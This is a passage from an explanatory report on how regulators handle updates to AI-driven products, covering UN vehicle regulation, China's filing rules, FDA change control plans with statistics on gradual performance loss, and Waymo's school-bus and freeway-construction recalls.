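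When the maker modifies the system, the safety case must still hold for the new version. According to a UN paper on AI in vehicle safety systems, summarized by GlobalAutoRegs, retraining produces a new system version, which needs to be verified, validated and assessed again before the maker deploys it under Regulation No. 156. Suppose a company's safety case includes the claim that its robotaxi yields to pedestrians at unmarked crossings, supported by 50,000 simulated crossings, 300 runs on a test track and a year of driving in two cities. After retraining, the company can repeat the simulations overnight and the track runs in a few weeks. It cannot repeat the year of driving, so it has to argue that the earlier driving is still some evidence of how the retrained system will behave. How fast makers can update automated vehicles will depend largely on how much of that argument authorities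 accept.

The regulation gives authorities only limited help with such judgments so far. In September 2026 the UK identified requirements in it that have no matching assessment provisions, and the reverse, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Countries do not expect to vote on the guidance document until March 2027. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, the international federation of motoring organizations, welcomes the rules but regards them as the start of an evolving framework, not as a definitive validation of the technology.

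### China's filing requirement

China requires carmakers to inform the government before each over-the-air upgrade, which Regulation No. 156 does not. Under rules that the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued in 2021, the maker must ensure that the upgraded vehicle will still meet the applicable laws and standards, and file the upgrade with the ministry beforehand. If the upgrade changes technical parameters that concern safety, energy use, environmental protection or theft prevention, the maker must apply to the ministry in advance. Makers may not add or update automated driving functions by software without approval.

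Under these rules, the lane-centering update would at least appear in a government file before it reached a car. An ordinary filing does not mean that officials have tested the software, and the maker still initially decides which case applies. But an official who disagrees can find the update without first auditing the company, and before crashes draw attention to it.

China also has a mandatory national standard for vehicle software updates, GB 44496-2024, which took effect for new vehicle types at the start of 2026. Like Regulation No. 156, it sets requirements for both the maker's management system and the vehicle. China therefore both audits the process and supervises individual updates, which takes makers time and requires a ministry with enough staff to read the filings. China's representative has said at the UN that the country's rules for automated driving will likewise build on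 the global draft and add more detailed provisions.

### A good process and a bad model

The main argument for auditing is that it can keep pace with frequent releases. A maker that updates its software every two weeks will release 78 updates during a three-year certificate, and an authority could hardly test each one for every approval it might affect. Auditors can also check things that a test of the finished car misses, such as whether the company keeps its test images separate from its training images.

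The Netherlands wants to extend this approach. In October 2026 it presented the idea of an AI management system to the UN. The system would operate alongside the existing ones for safety, cybersecurity and updates, and would cover training data, model development, validation, change control and monitoring. According to GlobalAutoRegs, one intended benefit is that authorities would not need special AI tests for each product or have to re-approve model updates.

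A company can follow a good process and still release a bad model. Regulation No. 156 requires the maker's verification and validation methods to be "appropriate", and requires a record that each update passed. A retrained lane network could go through every step, with forms signed by qualified engineers, new test images and a higher score than before. But if hardly any of those images show roadworks with yellow temporary lines over the old white ones, the network could have become worse at choosing between them without the tests showing it. An auditor who sampled the file would find it complete. To find the fault, the auditor would have to ask what the test images contain and know enough about roadworks to notice what is missing.

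Frequent releases make this weakness more serious. If each release independently has a probability *p* of containing a dangerous fault that the maker's process misses, the probability of at least one such fault in *n* releases is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 1%, the chance of at least one error in 78 releases is about 54%. The 1% is hypothetical, and real releases are not independent, since a company can learn from its mistakes or repeat them. Still, a process that is right 99 times out of 100 is not good enough for a maker that relies on it every fortnight, and an audit every three years could hardly distinguish it from one that is right 999 times out of 1,000.

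Testing every release would not remove the problem either. An examiner on a track sees a few dozen situations, and might also forget the yellow lines. Japan has raised a related concern about end-to-end driving systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decision. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary of Japan's October 2026 paper, such models give limited insight into how they reach decisions, their behavior can be hard to reproduce, and investigators may struggle to find the cause of an accident. An outside examiner would face these difficulties at least as much as the maker's own engineers.

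The objection therefore counts less against audits than against relying on them alone, and it also counts against the Dutch hope that model updates could go without re-approval. An authority could keep most of the benefit of scale if it picked a few releases at random each year and ran them on test scenarios the maker had never seen. The maker would not know which releases would be picked, so it would have a reason to prepare all of them properly. Regulation No. 156 does not require such tests on individual updates.

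### Who certifies the process

Under Regulation No. 156, a maker can obtain the certificate for its management system in one country and the type approval for its cars in another. Germany reported that one such case caused difficulties with both assessment and enforcement. In March 2026, it proposed requiring the same authority to issue both the certificate and the approval, for software updates and for cybersecurity.

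The UK disagreed, arguing in comments summarized by GlobalAutoRegs that a management system covers a manufacturer's entire organization, so the change would have huge consequences for companies that get approvals from several authorities. Such a company might need several certificates for the same processes. The UK also said that no such rule exists for ISO 9001 and ISO 14001, the widely used standards for quality and environmental management. It preferred to let authorities accept each other's certificates voluntarily, and to add rules on how they exchange information.

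By May the two countries had joined France, Luxembourg and the Netherlands in a common proposal on the responsibilities of approval authorities. GlobalAutoRegs lists amendments on this subject among those GRVA adopted in September 2026. It also lists the software identification provisions as adopted, but according to the session report the main proposal returns in January, so those provisions may not be fully settled.

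For learned software, Germany has the stronger argument. An authority deciding whether old steering tests still cover a car with new weights needs to know how the maker validates its neural networks, and the authority that audited the maker has that knowledge. The comparison with ISO 9001 is poor because nobody relies on an ISO 9001 certificate to let a company change the steering of 200,000 cars without seeking approval. The UK's solution could work if the certifying authority had to share its audit findings, including any weaknesses. With only the certificate, the second authority would know that the maker's process had passed, but not whether the auditors had examined how the maker tests neural networks.

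## Approving future changes in advance

A predetermined change control plan is a compromise between auditing how a maker handles updates in general and requiring a new submission to FDA for each changed device. While FDA is reviewing a device, the maker describes specific changes it expects to make later and the tests each must pass. If FDA authorizes the plan along with the device, the maker can make those changes without going back to the agency. FDA therefore judges a change before the maker builds it, and only the maker checks whether the finished version passes.

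### From discussion paper to statute

A learned model can improve with new data, but this is less useful if the maker needs a new clearance after every significant round of retraining. In an April 2019 discussion paper, FDA proposed that makers submit a list of anticipated changes, along with an "algorithm change protocol" for keeping the device safe as they made them. The biostatisticians Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) pointed out in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* that FDA had given no specific designs for this protocol. The proposal therefore left open how good an update would have to be.

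In December 2022, Congress created a legal basis for approving changes in advance by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which governs medical devices. A change consistent with an authorized plan needs neither a supplement nor a new 510(k). The changed device must keep its intended use, and a device with 510(k) clearance must also remain substantially equivalent to the older device that supported its clearance. FDA may require the plan to include performance requirements, labeling, and notification if the device does not work as intended under the plan. FDA staff said in the agency's webinar that section 515C took effect without further rules and covers all devices, with or without AI.

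FDA gave detailed advice for AI in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), issued in December 2024 after an April 2023 draft. Baumhardt (2025) writes in *Small Change* that the most noteworthy difference from the draft was the title, which FDA widened from machine learning to AI in general. FDA's reissue of the guidance (2025), which the law firm Knobbe Martens dates to 18 August 2025, keeps the same three-part plan. The guidance is not binding, and makers are not required to have a plan.

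### The three parts of a plan

The description of modifications lists the intended changes. The company with the surgical robot, for example, might have written that it would retrain its person detector on new images from the same type of camera, to raise the overall detection rate without lowering the rate for partly hidden people. FDA recommends listing a limited number of specific changes, with a reason for each and an estimate of how often the maker will update the device.

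The modification protocol sets out how the maker will develop, test and release each change. FDA expects it to cover four subjects:

- **Data management:** how the maker will collect and label new data, and how it will keep the test data away from the people developing the model.
- **Retraining:** which parts of the model may change, and what triggers retraining, such as a certain amount of new data.
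- **Performance evaluation:** the study design, measurements, statistical tests and pass marks.
- **Update procedures:** how the maker will deliver the update, inform users and monitor the device afterwards.

The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the planned changes. It compares the device with each change to the unchanged device, then considers how the changes affect one another and their combined effect. If the software controls hardware, the maker also has to consider how the changes affect the hardware. For instance, a detector that reacts sooner might make a surgical robot's arm stop more abruptly, which could matter if the instrument is inside a patient.

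FDA treats the plan as part of the device. The authorization letter gives the plan's title and version number, and only one version of the plan can be authorized for a device at a time. If FDA and the maker cannot agree on a plan, FDA may still authorize the device once the maker withdraws the plan. For a high-risk device, FDA must refuse the plan if the maker's production methods or controls do not meet the quality system rules. That makes sense, because the maker must use its quality system to do much of the reviewing that FDA would otherwise do.

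### Which changes suit a plan

A change belongs in a plan only if it would otherwise need a new submission, aims to maintain or improve safety or effectiveness, and is specific enough to test. FDA gives three types of change that may qualify. A maker may retrain a model on more of the same kind of data to improve its measured performance. It may extend the software to new sources of input, such as another brand of scanner, or add a limited new input, such as the patient's age. It may also improve the device for a subgroup of the patients it already covers, once there is enough data on that subgroup.

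A change can test well and still fall outside a plan. In one of FDA's hypothetical examples, software looks for misplaced feeding tubes on chest X-rays, and its plan covers retraining to find more of them. The maker uses the same images to train a function that detects collapsed lungs, and this function is just as accurate. It still needs a new submission because the plan did not mention collapsed lungs. Similarly, the maker of an intensive care monitor may retrain it under a plan to reduce false alarms. If the new version can also predict a crisis before it begins, the maker cannot advertise that ability without going back to FDA.

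Plans can cover both manual and automatic changes. In a manual change, a person takes part in at least one step, such as reviewing the test results. In an automatic change, which FDA also calls continuous learning, software puts the new version into use by itself. FDA is willing to consider plans for automatic changes, but warns that they are more complex. It suggests that makers define boundaries for them and discuss them with the agency before submitting anything, but does not specify what boundaries would be suitable. In its report on the final guidance, Healthcare Dive described the AI devices then on the market as locked, or frozen. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* cautions that an authorized plan is not blanket permission for autonomous learning.

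The plan must also state whether a change will reach all devices or only some. A local change adapts the device to one hospital or even one patient, and the maker must explain which local conditions justify it. FDA's example is software that recommends ventilator settings. The maker retrains it for patients with a particular condition and installs the new version only at the hospitals concerned. Users there need labeling that matches their version. Local changes could make a device more accurate, but they create more versions to test, and a small hospital may not have enough patients with the condition to test its version properly.

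### From an authorized plan to an update

For each later change, FDA's flowchart takes the maker through these steps:

1. The maker checks whether the description of modifications includes the change. If it does not, the maker applies the ordinary test for whether a change needs a new submission.
2. If the description includes the change, the maker checks whether it has followed the protocol's methods and met its performance criteria. If so, it documents the change and can release it.
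3. If it has not, the maker again applies the ordinary test. A new submission is then likely, since plans contain only changes that would normally need one.

In FDA's ventilator example, a maker retrains the software as planned but has to use a different reference standard, the method for determining the correct answer. The maker needs a new submission even though the plan includes the change. A maker that releases a significant change without following its plan is generally selling an adulterated and misbranded device, and FDA can seek a seizure or an injunction.

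When a new version misses its pass mark, the protocol should commit the maker to recording the failure and not releasing the change. The maker may repeat the test only if it finds that the cause had nothing to do with the plan. This is reasonable if, say, someone loaded the wrong test files, but a maker that is too ready to find such causes could repeat the test until the update passes. If an inadequate version has a 5% chance of passing any one test, it has about a 19% chance of passing at least one of four independent tests. An inspector could detect this pattern, but only by checking the record of failures.

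Changing the plan itself will generally require a new submission. When the maker next submits the device for another reason, it should summarize the changes it has made under the plan, though FDA does not intend to review their adequacy again. FDA also suggests that makers consider whether they will have a plan to restore the previous version after a bad update, "if applicable". A maker could therefore have an authorized plan for updating a device without a plan for reversing those updates.

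### An example: software for lung scans

Fibresolve, from the US company IMVARIA, analyzes chest CT scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. In 2024, FDA authorized it and its change control plan through the De Novo pathway, which is for new types of device with no equivalent already on sale. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company used the plan to produce a second version.

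The original version used only the scan. For the new version, the developers added a second neural network that also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, a measure of how much air they can breathe out. The software combines the results of both networks. If the breathing test is missing, it falls back on the original version. The plan had specified this kind of change in advance, so a change can evidently be "specific" and still be substantial.

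The developers ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. They measured sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the software identifies, and specificity, the share of people without it whom the software rules out. The protocol required statistical evidence that each measure was no more than 10 percentage points worse than before. The new version also had to meet the original's absolute requirements of a sensitivity above 30% and a specificity above 80%.

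The update passed, with sensitivity rising from 41.0% to 44.6% and specificity from 86.6% to 88.0%. The gain in sensitivity amounts to three more correct diagnoses among patients with the disease, and neither difference was statistically significant. Among patients whose lungs still worked well, both versions detected only 11.8% of cases. The trial therefore supports the claim that the update did no great harm, but it is much weaker evidence that the update helped.

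In practice, the absolute requirement is stricter than the 10-point margin, which looks generous for software that finds only 41% of cases. With 83 patients, the software has to identify about 33 of them, or 40%, before a statistical test at the usual 5% level can show that its true sensitivity exceeds 30%. As long as the company has to pass that test on those patients, further updates can't lower measured sensitivity much below its original level.

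Testing each version on the same 300 patients makes versions easy to compare, but if developers use the results to adjust the next version, the model can gradually become suited to those patients and no others. FDA asks makers who reuse test data how they will prevent this. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues report that none of the test patients were among the training cases, which addresses the most direct form of the problem but doesn't stop developers from tailoring the model to repeated test results.

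### How many makers have plans

Fibresolve is unusual in having a plan. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans*, searched FDA's databases for AI-enabled devices authorized from 2023 to 2025. They found 794 devices, of which only 43 (5.4%) had an authorized plan, according to Eglovitch (2026) in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. FDA authorized the earliest of the 43 in the third quarter of 2023.

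Dabek and colleagues also found that a list of modifications was public for 90% of the authorized plans, a modification protocol for 83%, a plan for notifying users for 74% and an impact assessment for 72%. All four elements were public for 72%. FDA recommends that public summaries include the planned changes, test methods, performance requirements and means of informing users, so a hospital should be able to find out in advance how its device might change, but for more than a quarter of these devices at least one of the four elements was not public.

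Among the devices with a notification plan, 70% would inform users through changes to the labeling or instructions, 33% through notices in the software's interface, 30% through direct correspondence and 18% through release notes. More than half of these plans used at least two methods. Changing the instructions does little to inform a doctor who learned to use the device a year ago and has no reason to read them again.

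Dabek and colleagues call the low take-up a possible missed opportunity to improve devices. They found that makers with differing levels of experience had obtained plans, and concluded that the barriers to take-up remain unidentified. One plausible explanation is that many makers do not know, when they first seek authorization, what they will want to change in two years. Others may expect to make only changes that would not need a new submission. According to *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, FDA reaffirmed plans as its preferred framework when it refused a 510(k) review exemption for software that helps doctors detect disease on scans.

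### How small losses add up

Updates under a plan can add up in the same way as small changes under the ordinary 510(k) test. New drugs raise a similar problem. Researchers often test whether a new drug is "non-inferior", meaning not worse than an existing one by more than a set margin. If each new drug only has to be non-inferior to the one before, the standard can slip a little every time. Statisticians call this biocreep, and Feng and colleagues warn that the risk is greater for software because makers can change it easily and quickly.

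If each version may be worse than the last by a margin of up to *d*, then *k* updates can reduce performance by up to *k* × *d*. Suppose a device starts with a sensitivity of 92%, the margin is one percentage point, and the maker releases eight updates. Sensitivity could fall to 92 − 8 × 1 = 84% without any update exceeding the margin. Out of 1,000 patients with the disease, the original version would miss 80 and the eighth update would miss 160.

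If the maker compares every version with the original, sensitivity cannot fall below 91%, however many updates there are, so the device would miss at most 90 in 1,000 patients with the condition.

A fixed comparator does not protect improvements, however. If the third update raised sensitivity to 96%, the fourth could lower it to 91% and still pass. FDA recommends testing each new version against both the original and the latest version. If the same margin applied to both comparisons, sensitivity could not drop that far in one update, but it could still fall from 96% to 91% over five. Feng and colleagues examined a stricter rule, under which each update must be acceptable compared with every version approved so far. The table shows the lowest sensitivity that each rule permits in the example.

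| What the maker compares the update with | After eight updates that each lose as much as possible | After an update has reached 96% |
|---|---|---|
| Latest version only | 84% | Can fall by one point per update, without limit |
| Original only | 91% | Can fall to 91% in one update |
| Original and latest version | 91% | Can fall to 91%, one point at a time |
| Every approved version | 91% | Cannot fall below 95% |

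These figures assume that the maker knows each version's true sensitivity, but it can only estimate this from a sample, so some bad updates will pass by chance. If each test has a 5% chance of passing an update that falls just short of the standard, the chance that at least one such update passes in eight independent tests is about 34%. Feng and colleagues address this with an error budget. Each test uses up part of the permitted risk of a bad approval, and that part becomes available again after a set time. This keeps the total risk over any period of that length below a chosen limit.

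Simulations compared the policies using software that sorted patients into two groups. In one simulation, the maker kept proposing updates that slightly worsened either sensitivity or specificity and slightly improved the other, alternating between the two, so that both declined overall. The original version scored about 79% on both measures. When updates were compared only with the latest version, the maker released about nine, and both measures ended at about 72%. Comparing updates with the original kept both at about 78%, as did the policy with an error budget and comparison with every approved version.

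In another simulation, the proposed updates first improved and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. Of the policies that tested updates, the policy of comparing them only with the original version did worst. Because the original was easy to beat, this policy approved about 42 updates, both good and bad. Performance ended at 75%, compared with 80% under the stricter policy.

The stricter policy also delays good updates. When every proposed update was a large improvement, average performance over the whole period was about 75% with the error budget, 77% with comparison to the latest version and 79% with no tests. Feng and colleagues conclude that the error-controlled policies they designed cannot limit mistakes indefinitely without a large loss in average performance. They suggest that a fully automatic process may not suit a regulator that wants both lasting control and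 quick approval of good updates. Human experts might instead carry out a thorough review every couple of years, with an automatic policy in between.

The guarantees of these approval policies also assume that patients and data stay much the same. When the relative quality of two versions kept changing, the stricter policy approved bad updates that happened to look good when tested, and patients would have been better off with the original. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) studies policies designed to control errors when the population shifts.

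Even under stable conditions, a narrow margin requires a lot of data. Suppose two versions are equally good but disagree on a share *q* of the patients with the disease. To have an 80% chance of showing that the new version is not worse by more than *d*, with a 5% risk of wrongly passing one that is, a maker needs roughly

*n* = 6.2 × *q* / *d*²

such patients. If the versions disagree on 4% of them, a margin of one percentage point takes about 2,500 patients, while a margin of 10 points takes only about 25. This helps explain why a company with 83 patients would choose a wide margin. It also means that FDA's decision about the margin is partly a decision about how much data the maker must collect before each update.

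### A plan for a robot with open-ended tasks

Surgical systems are the medical devices most like general robots, and surgeons have an interest in seeing them improve. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from the surgical society SAGES, argues that without well-designed plans, regulation could delay useful improvements to AI-based surgical technology. But a surgical robot performs a limited set of procedures in an operating room with trained staff, while a home robot that takes spoken requests might have to both fold laundry and carry hot soup past a toddler.

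If an authority required a plan for such a robot, on the FDA model, the plan would first have to state an intended use, and "household chores" would exclude hardly anything. FDA can judge a plan for feeding tube software because detecting misplaced tubes is a narrow purpose, and it is fairly clear what would fall outside it. If the purpose covers every chore, the maker could present almost any new ability as an improvement to an existing one.

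The maker would then have to set a pass mark for each kind of change, which it could do for a fixed list of tasks. With 50 tasks, 20 situations for each (a wet floor, a pet underfoot, a child reaching for the object) and 100 trials of each combination, every update would need 100,000 trials. At two minutes per trial, 20 robots working around the clock would finish in about a week. However, 100 trials without an accident show only that the accident rate is probably below 3%, which might be good enough for folding towels but not for carrying boiling water.

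More trials would help, but the number needed soon becomes impractical for rare accidents. To show with 95% confidence that a robot seriously injures someone less than once in 100,000 hours, a maker needs about 300,000 hours without such an injury, and it would have to start again after any update that could affect the result. A large fleet could accumulate those hours within days, but only by running the new version in people's homes, and the test should be finished before that happens.

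Robots also need a different kind of test. IMVARIA could run two versions of its software on the same stored scans because the software's answer does not alter the scan, but a robot's movements change what its cameras see next. If a new version reaches for a cup from the left instead of the right, a recording of the old version does not show what would happen. The maker needs new physical trials or a simulator, and controllers that work well in simulation may behave differently on a real robot. Stored data remain useful for testing separate components, such as a detector that only has to find people in images.

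The strongest argument for an open-ended plan is that the maker would not need to list every task. It could draw a random sample of the requests that owners actually make, test each version on the sample, and require that it cause no more accidents than the original. The policies that Feng and colleagues studied work this way, since they judge a model only by its results and not by how it works inside. But the statistical guarantee depends on the sample matching what owners ask for, and an update changes what they ask for. Once a robot can chop vegetables, people will ask it to, and the old sample will contain no tasks that involve knives.

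A workable plan would therefore have to be narrower than the robot's advertised purpose. It could cover retraining the person detector, with separate pass marks for children, wheelchair users and partly hidden people, and with each group's results compared with those of both the original version and the best so far. It could also cover better performance on a list of tested tasks. Some protections could be made impossible for any update to change, such as speed and force limits and an emergency brake that does not depend on the learned model. A robot could stay within those limits and still tip a kettle over someone's hand, so the plan would also need to exclude tasks involving hot liquids, blades and similar hazards until the maker had tested them specifically.

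Under such a plan, a robot authorized to load a dishwasher could become faster and more reliable at it without another review. The maker would have to go back to the authority before the robot could start ironing, even if the new skill came from the same training data and worked just as well in the maker's tests.

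## Releasing updates without approval and correcting them by recall

An American carmaker does not need a change control plan because it does not need approval to change its software. It can send new driving software to all its cars at any time, and the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), may first hear of the update after an accident. The main legal control is the recall. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has filed several recalls since late 2025, and they illustrate how recalls work for software that keeps changing.

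### From self-certification to recall

Under chapter 301 of title 49 of the US Code, carmakers certify that their vehicles meet safety standards. These standards deal mostly with equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags, and include no driving test for an automated system. The certificate covers the vehicle as first sold. After that, the maker may not knowingly disable equipment that a standard requires, so it could not send out an update that switched off the brake lights. But an update that changes how a robotaxi behaves near a school bus disables no such equipment, and the company alone decides when to release it.

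If the update turns out to be dangerous, the usual sequence is this:

1. The maker notices the fault, or NHTSA opens an investigation after complaints, crash reports or news stories. NHTSA can demand documents and data.
2. Once the maker determines that the fault is a safety defect, it has five working days to report it. A defect can lie in how a vehicle performs as well as in a broken part, and it concerns safety if it creates an unreasonable risk of accidents. If the maker refuses to act, NHTSA can order a recall.
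3. The maker's report describes the defect, the number of vehicles, the events that led to the decision and the remedy. The maker must notify owners and remedy the defect free of charge.
4. If NHTSA doubts that the remedy worked, it can open a recall query, which may lead it to demand a new or wider recall.

A voluntary recall does not necessarily mean that vehicles are taken off the road or returned to a garage. In June 2026, ABC7 Los Angeles explained in an editor's note to *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026) that it had been wrong to report that Waymo was pulling almost 4,000 robotaxis off the road. "Voluntary" means only that NHTSA did not order the recall. NHTSA's acknowledgment of the same filing, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), describes a recall "conducted pursuant to Federal law". A maker can deliver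 the remedy faster by sending it over the air, but its legal duties are the same as for a repair in a garage.

### The school bus recall

An update caused the fault. On 20 August 2025, Waymo released software that changed how its cars predict what other road users will do, and it was in wide use by mid-September. The cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on while the red lights were still flashing. Waymo gave this explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Testing the old feature and the new predictions separately might not have revealed the danger.

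Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. NHTSA learned of the problem from a news report about a Waymo car in Atlanta that had driven around the front of a school bus, close to children getting off. The agency opened an investigation on 17 October. In the opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), NHTSA estimated that 2,000 vehicles had the system and reasoned that, at about two million miles of driving a week, there had probably been similar incidents already.

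On 30 October a Waymo safety committee decided to send out a fix ahead of the normal release schedule. The company validated the fix and installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November. It could in principle have gone back to its pre-August software, but that would also have undone whatever else the August release improved.

Waymo wrote to the Austin Independent School District on 5 November that software updates were in place to resolve the issue. The district's lawyers replied on 20 November with Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025). They counted 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, an average of 1.5 a week. Five happened after Waymo's letter, one of them while a student was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m.

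Those five violations do not prove that the fix had failed, because some of the cars may not have received it yet. Later violations are harder to explain that way, and The Washington Times (2025) reported that Austin officials knew of at least three after 17 November. On 24 November, Topka (2025), an NHTSA official, asked Waymo in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether it had stopped driving at those hours and whether it had a suitable fix. Waymo kept driving, and a district spokesperson complained in Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025) that the company disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk. Waymo believed that the November updates had made its cars better than human drivers in this situation.

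On 2 December, Waymo's safety board reviewed the problem, including figures on how often human drivers illegally pass school buses, and decided to conduct a recall, which the company announced three days later. Waymo considered its recent fixes sufficient and would not suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Its chief safety officer told NPR that Waymo would keep analyzing its cars' performance and making necessary fixes (Michigan Public, 2025).

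The recall report of 10 December covers 3,067 vehicles. Waymo owned all of them, so it had no other owners to notify. Every vehicle had received the remedy by 17 November, so the recall changed nothing in any car. The report put on public record which release had caused the fault, how many vehicles had run it and what Waymo had done about it, and it gave NHTSA a stated remedy to check.

NHTSA also sought its own evidence. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), dated 3 December, it demanded the exact software version in each car at the time of each incident, every related change since March 2020, and any planned for the next 120 days. It also asked what part remote staff played and how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. A company that fails to answer such a request faces penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, capped at about $139 million for a related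 series of violations. The answers would give the agency a far more detailed history of updates than an inspector could get from an RXSWIN, but NHTSA asks for such a history only after it suspects a problem.

### Did the remedy work?

By late January 2026, Austin had documented 23 illegal passes, and the district's spokesperson told Education Week (2026) that they had continued after the recall. The count rose by four in nine weeks that included school holidays, which suggests that violations became rarer but did not stop.

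One of the January cases had a different cause from the one in the recall report. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but cannot order recalls, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January, an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus in Austin and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus's extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the stopped bus.

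The November software may have done what Waymo designed it to do in that case. Waymo had defined the defect as a software fault that made the car give too much weight to getting out of the way, but Texas law forbids passing a stopped school bus for any reason. A remedy can fix the defect a company reported and still leave children exposed to much the same danger.

On 6 November 2026, almost a year after the fix, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles. The agency will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents, according to a Reuters report carried in Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA says most of the incidents it identified happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix. In Austin's January count, however, at least 14 of the 23 incidents came before 5 November, so NHTSA must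 know of many incidents missing from the district's count. Outsiders can't compare the figures because NHTSA keeps its total confidential, as the news site Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out. The site adds that a query is not a finding that the fix failed.

Waymo replied that it has significantly improved its cars' behavior around school buses and has received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but citations are an incomplete measure. The first case that Waymo found in September 2025 led to no citation, and the months since March include the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

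How long would it take to show that a remedy of this kind works? If violations happen independently at an average rate of *λ* per week, the chance of seeing none in *t* weeks is

*e*^(−*λt*)

At Austin's earlier rate of 1.5 violations a week, two weeks without one would happen by chance only about 5% of the time, so such a gap would suggest that the fix had some effect. Showing with the same confidence that the rate had fallen by at least 90%, to 0.15 a week, would take 20 weeks without a violation, more than half a school year. A company that updates its cars regularly will have replaced the software before then, probably more than once. The number of cars may also have grown, so NHTSA needs to know how often they encounter school buses as well as how often they pass them.

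### Freeway construction zones

In April 2026, six Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones on freeways in Phoenix, one on 11 April and five on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to improve how its cars recognized and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, decided on 8 June to conduct a recall, and reported it to NHTSA on 12 June.

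NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 vehicles. Waymo wrote that the system had given too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognize the construction zone, or both. The school bus fault appeared with a single release, but this recall covers the driving system as far back as March 2022, so Waymo had no earlier version without the fault to restore.

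The cars did not yet have a remedy when Waymo filed the report. The company began installing one on 16 June, resumed freeway driving on 25 June and finished the installation by 29 June, according to the amended report that NHTSA received on 2 July. The new software recognized construction zones better, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also began avoiding planned roadworks and let remote assistants do more if a car entered a closed area. Waymo did not need NHTSA's approval to return to the freeway.

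Waymo's cars began entering closed lanes again in the fall. According to Rivers (2026), *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, documents for a new recall describe eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Waymo says none caused a collision or an injury. Another car tried to overtake police officers who were holding back traffic, and drove briefly onto the shoulder. California then barred Waymo from the state's freeways, and the company stopped freeway trips nationwide.

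*Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* (Chen, 2026) reported on 21 November that the recall, number 26E086, followed the ban. It covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole driverless fleet. At the end of the month, Waymo was still working on a final remedy, and the cars were staying off freeways. On the same day as this recall, Waymo filed another for cars that did not stay stopped when police signaled by hand, a fault it had already corrected with software.

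Waymo had filed two earlier recalls without a final remedy, one in June for the construction zones and one in May for flooded roads. The May recall followed an incident on 20 April 2026, when an empty Waymo car detected flood water on a road with a 40 mph limit and slowed down but did not stop. The company changed its maps and weather rules the same day to keep cars away from higher-speed roads that might flood. It later recalled 3,791 vehicles while still developing the final remedy, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

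Restricting where a machine operates protects people sooner than new software can, and it gives engineers time to find the cause of the fault. The weakness in the federal system is that the maker decides when to lift the restriction. Waymo kept its cars off freeways for about five weeks in May and June. It then judged the new software good enough, and a little over three months later its cars were driving into closed lanes again.

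### What state permits add

The federal government sets safety standards for vehicles, while states decide who may drive on their roads. Some states treat an automated driving system somewhat like a driver and require a permit. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles issues permits for driverless cars and can restrict or suspend them. The department banned Waymo from freeways over what its spokesperson called "an imminent hazard to public safety", citing cars that had repeatedly entered construction zones where people were working.

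The department could impose the ban without showing which software release was at fault or waiting for Waymo to conclude that it had a defect. Waymo also has to satisfy the department before it can resume freeway driving, whereas under a federal recall it can resume when it is satisfied with its own remedy.

Austin's school district had no such power, because Texas law prevents local bodies from regulating how automated vehicles operate. The district could ask Waymo to keep its cars away during school hours, but Waymo could refuse. The district did issue $300 tickets, according to the Reuters report that Bot Mutiny summarizes, but fines that small give a large company little reason to suspend a service. A 2025 Texas law has since introduced a state authorization for driverless operators, which the state's motor vehicle department can suspend.

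A permit controls where and when cars drive more directly than it controls which software they run, and it applies only within the state that issues it. Waymo itself chose to stop driving on freeways in the rest of the country. Permits also depend on the state's control of public roads, which gives the state no obvious power over a robot that works in a kitchen.

### Recall and continuous improvement

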